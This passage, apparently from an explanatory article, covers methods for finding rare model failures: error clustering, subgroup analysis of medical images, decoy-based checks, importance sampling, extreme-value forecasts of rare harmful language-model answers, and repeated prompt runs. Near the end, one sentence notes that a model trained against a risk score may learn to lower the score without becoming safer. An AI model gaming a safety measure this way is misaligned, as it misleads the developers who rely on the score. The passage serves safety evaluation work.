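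People were more likely to be right when they saw clusters from the two tools than when they saw random errors, but different people often drew different conclusions from the same cluster. A description that fitted most of the images was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few.

Plumb and colleagues explain how a cluster of errors can mislead even when its images clearly belong together. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people, and the tool returns only the 10% that the model got wrong. Everyone will agree that the cluster shows zebras with people, and they may conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. A description is safe to use only after someone has collected new cases that fit it, including ones the model gets right, and measured the error rate on them.

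### Medical images with missing records

Hospitals often lack metadata, the recorded facts about an image such as the patient's age or scanner type. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a version of Domino could find failing groups without metadata. They formed 15 clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so their results don't depend on the errors used to form the clusters.

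On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some clusters and around 90% in most. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low. On images of skin lesions, accuracy in one cluster was only 5%.

That cluster contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones. The model classified only about 37 of them correctly, so it must have called at least 684 of the harmless lesions malignant. The cluster therefore consists almost entirely of false alarms and is of little use for judging how often the model misses cancers. The method may also have contributed to the low accuracy, because it clusters images partly by the model's predictions. If a cluster contains mostly lesions that the model called malignant, its accuracy will be close to the model's precision, which is usually low for a rare disease. A developer should check how many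 cancers the model missed in each cluster before deciding which one is most dangerous.

The clusters were also hard to name. On skin images they matched visible features such as colour and size, but on chest X-rays they didn't match sex, age or ethnicity, so it is unclear what the X-rays with the worst results had in common.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for finding failing groups when nobody has recorded attributes such as age or image quality. CAPRA estimates these attributes from the image itself and corrects the estimates using a small set of images whose attributes are known. Testers can then look for failures by age or image quality.

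Li and colleagues also gave the guessed groups to five methods for training models to do well on every group, and tested each method on eye photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose in 11. On eye photographs, the method that did best went from 66.9% to 79.0% worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy fell only on chest X-rays, with a method that already did well on them. It dropped from 77.7% to 74.5%, and balanced accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 81.0%.

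On eye photographs, CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely linked to errors for 83% of images, compared with 38% for clusters based on the images alone. On chest X-rays the figures were about equal, at 71% and 72%. CAPRA can find failures only along attributes that someone has chosen and labelled on the small set, so it would not have found the chest drains unless someone had thought to label them. It would help a hospital that suspects image quality matters but has never recorded it.

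### Why a search misses a group or invents one

Failing cases can form a cluster only if their vectors differ from those of other cases. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, every tool had trouble with groups defined by an object's position in the picture. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested trained models on photographs, vectors from the failing model itself scored nearly 15 points lower than vectors from CLIP. The gap was much smaller for failures caused by shortcuts, probably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

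Small groups can go unnoticed inside larger clusters. If 10,000 cases are split into 25 clusters, the average cluster has 400, so a failing group of 30 hardly changes its cluster's error rate. More clusters would help, but the error rate in each would be less certain.

The search can also return a group that isn't really failing. A program that sorts cases partly by their errors will produce some clusters with high error rates even if the errors are random. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. For each yes-or-no property on a list, such as whether a question is long, it measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without that property. It then shuffles the yeses and noes at random to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance.

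Suppose testers examine 40 real properties and 100 decoys for differences of at least 20 points. If five decoys reach that threshold, about 5% of the real properties, or two, should reach it by luck. If four real properties reach it, perhaps half of them are false findings. JANUS raises the threshold until the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%. It then checks each remaining difference on cases held back from the search, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

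Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had designed to vary in difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more. On samples from two public benchmarks, another tool found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed no patterns.

The benchmarks may still have held real patterns, because with samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS found a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to find it 80% of the time. The decoys were also no better than older methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction confirmed the same six patterns and gave fewer false reports when no pattern existed. The check on held-back cases is probably more useful than the decoys, because it cut false reports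 for both methods.

All of these searches start from one model's errors, so they find performance gaps. To look for a tail regression, developers could cluster the cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, then compare both models on fresh cases from the worst clusters. Fresh cases are essential because a cluster chosen for the new model's errors will make that model look worse than it is.

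No search of the test results can reveal a failing group if the test set contains no examples of it. Testers then have to collect different cases or estimate the risk from the ones they have.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling works like an enriched test set: testers include more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweight the results. If n is the number of cases tested, the estimate is

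failure rate in use = (1/n) × Σ fail × (frequency in use / frequency in the test),

where fail is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dangerous type of case makes up one in 100,000 cases in use, but testers make it one in ten of their 1,000 test cases. If the model fails on 20 of those 100 cases and on none of the others, each failure gets a weight of 0.0001, and the estimated failure rate is two per million. A random sample would need about 500,000 cases to contain even one such failure on average.

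The method works only if testers know how common each type is in use and sample every type that can fail. A type they never sample adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. The estimate can also be unstable. If the model had failed on one of the 900 ordinary cases, the estimate would have risen from two per million to about 1,100 per million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) say in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that importance sampling can be accurate. But they point out that it involves causing many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

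### Extrapolating from the highest risks

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a test with one answer per prompt may show no harmful answers even when some prompts have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those small chances to forecast how a model will behave on many more prompts. Testers can often calculate these chances directly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

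If p is the chance that a prompt leads to the unwanted answer, the prompt's score is

ψ = −log(−log p).

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, and this score is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

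The forecast is easier to follow if we write the chance as 10 to the power −k. A straight line then means that k shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose testers score 1,000 prompts with an old and a new model. For simplicity, this example draws each line through two points instead of ten:

| Chance of a harmful answer | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
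| Exceeded by 1 prompt in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Exceeded by 1 prompt in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Exceeded by 1 prompt in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Exceeded by 1 prompt in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 3.1% |

For the old model, k falls from 6 to 4. Dividing by 1.5 again at each step gives 2.67 and then 1.78. For the new model, k falls faster, from 7 to 4.2. The new model therefore looks safer at both measured points but has a higher forecast risk in large-scale use, so a tail regression could go undetected in a test of 1,000 prompts.

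A difference as small as 1.7% against 3.1% would mean little in practice. Jones and colleagues tested Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest chance of a specific harmful answer to any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average error was still below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

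Many small risks can also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that people will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour in response to the model. The sample must also include the riskiest kinds of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a type with a 50% chance of a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of that type, in which case the old model's forecast for 100,000 prompts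 would still be 1.7%. But those 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one prompt of that type.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user messages marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. On new sets of toxic messages, a cautious version of this training reduced one small model's squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and changed its other behaviour very little. The training requires scores for a large set of prompts, so it best suits developers who will need many later forecasts from small tests. A model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so Schwarzer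 and Niekum recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

### Repeating the prompts most likely to fail

Testers can also run each prompt many times. A prompt with a 1% chance of a bad answer has a 95% chance of passing all five of five runs, but only a 22% chance of passing all 150 of 150. Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts are worth the extra runs.

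They gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to two small open models, first five times each and then 150 times in a separate test:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Running each prompt more than five times hardly changed the average rate of unsafe answers, but it doubled the number of prompts known to cause one for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average but far too few to find the risky prompts.

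Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program on the first five runs to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, and ranked the prompts that had passed all five by predicted risk of failure. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer test for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. A much simpler rule did nearly as well for Qwen. It ranked each prompt by its similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and its top 10% contained about 24% of the prompts that failed in the longer test.

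The ranking saves money, but about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside its top 10%. Because it learns from failures that have already appeared, it is least likely to help with kinds that the first five runs never produced.

Some of the hidden failures may not be real. Another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human's on 80% of a sample of 200. Even a much more accurate judge, one that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, would make about 14% of safe prompts appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. Among prompts that passed the first five runs, 16.0% failed in the longer test with Qwen and 3.8% with Gemma. If a prompt produces one bad answer in 150, testers should have a person read that answer before treating the prompt as dangerous.
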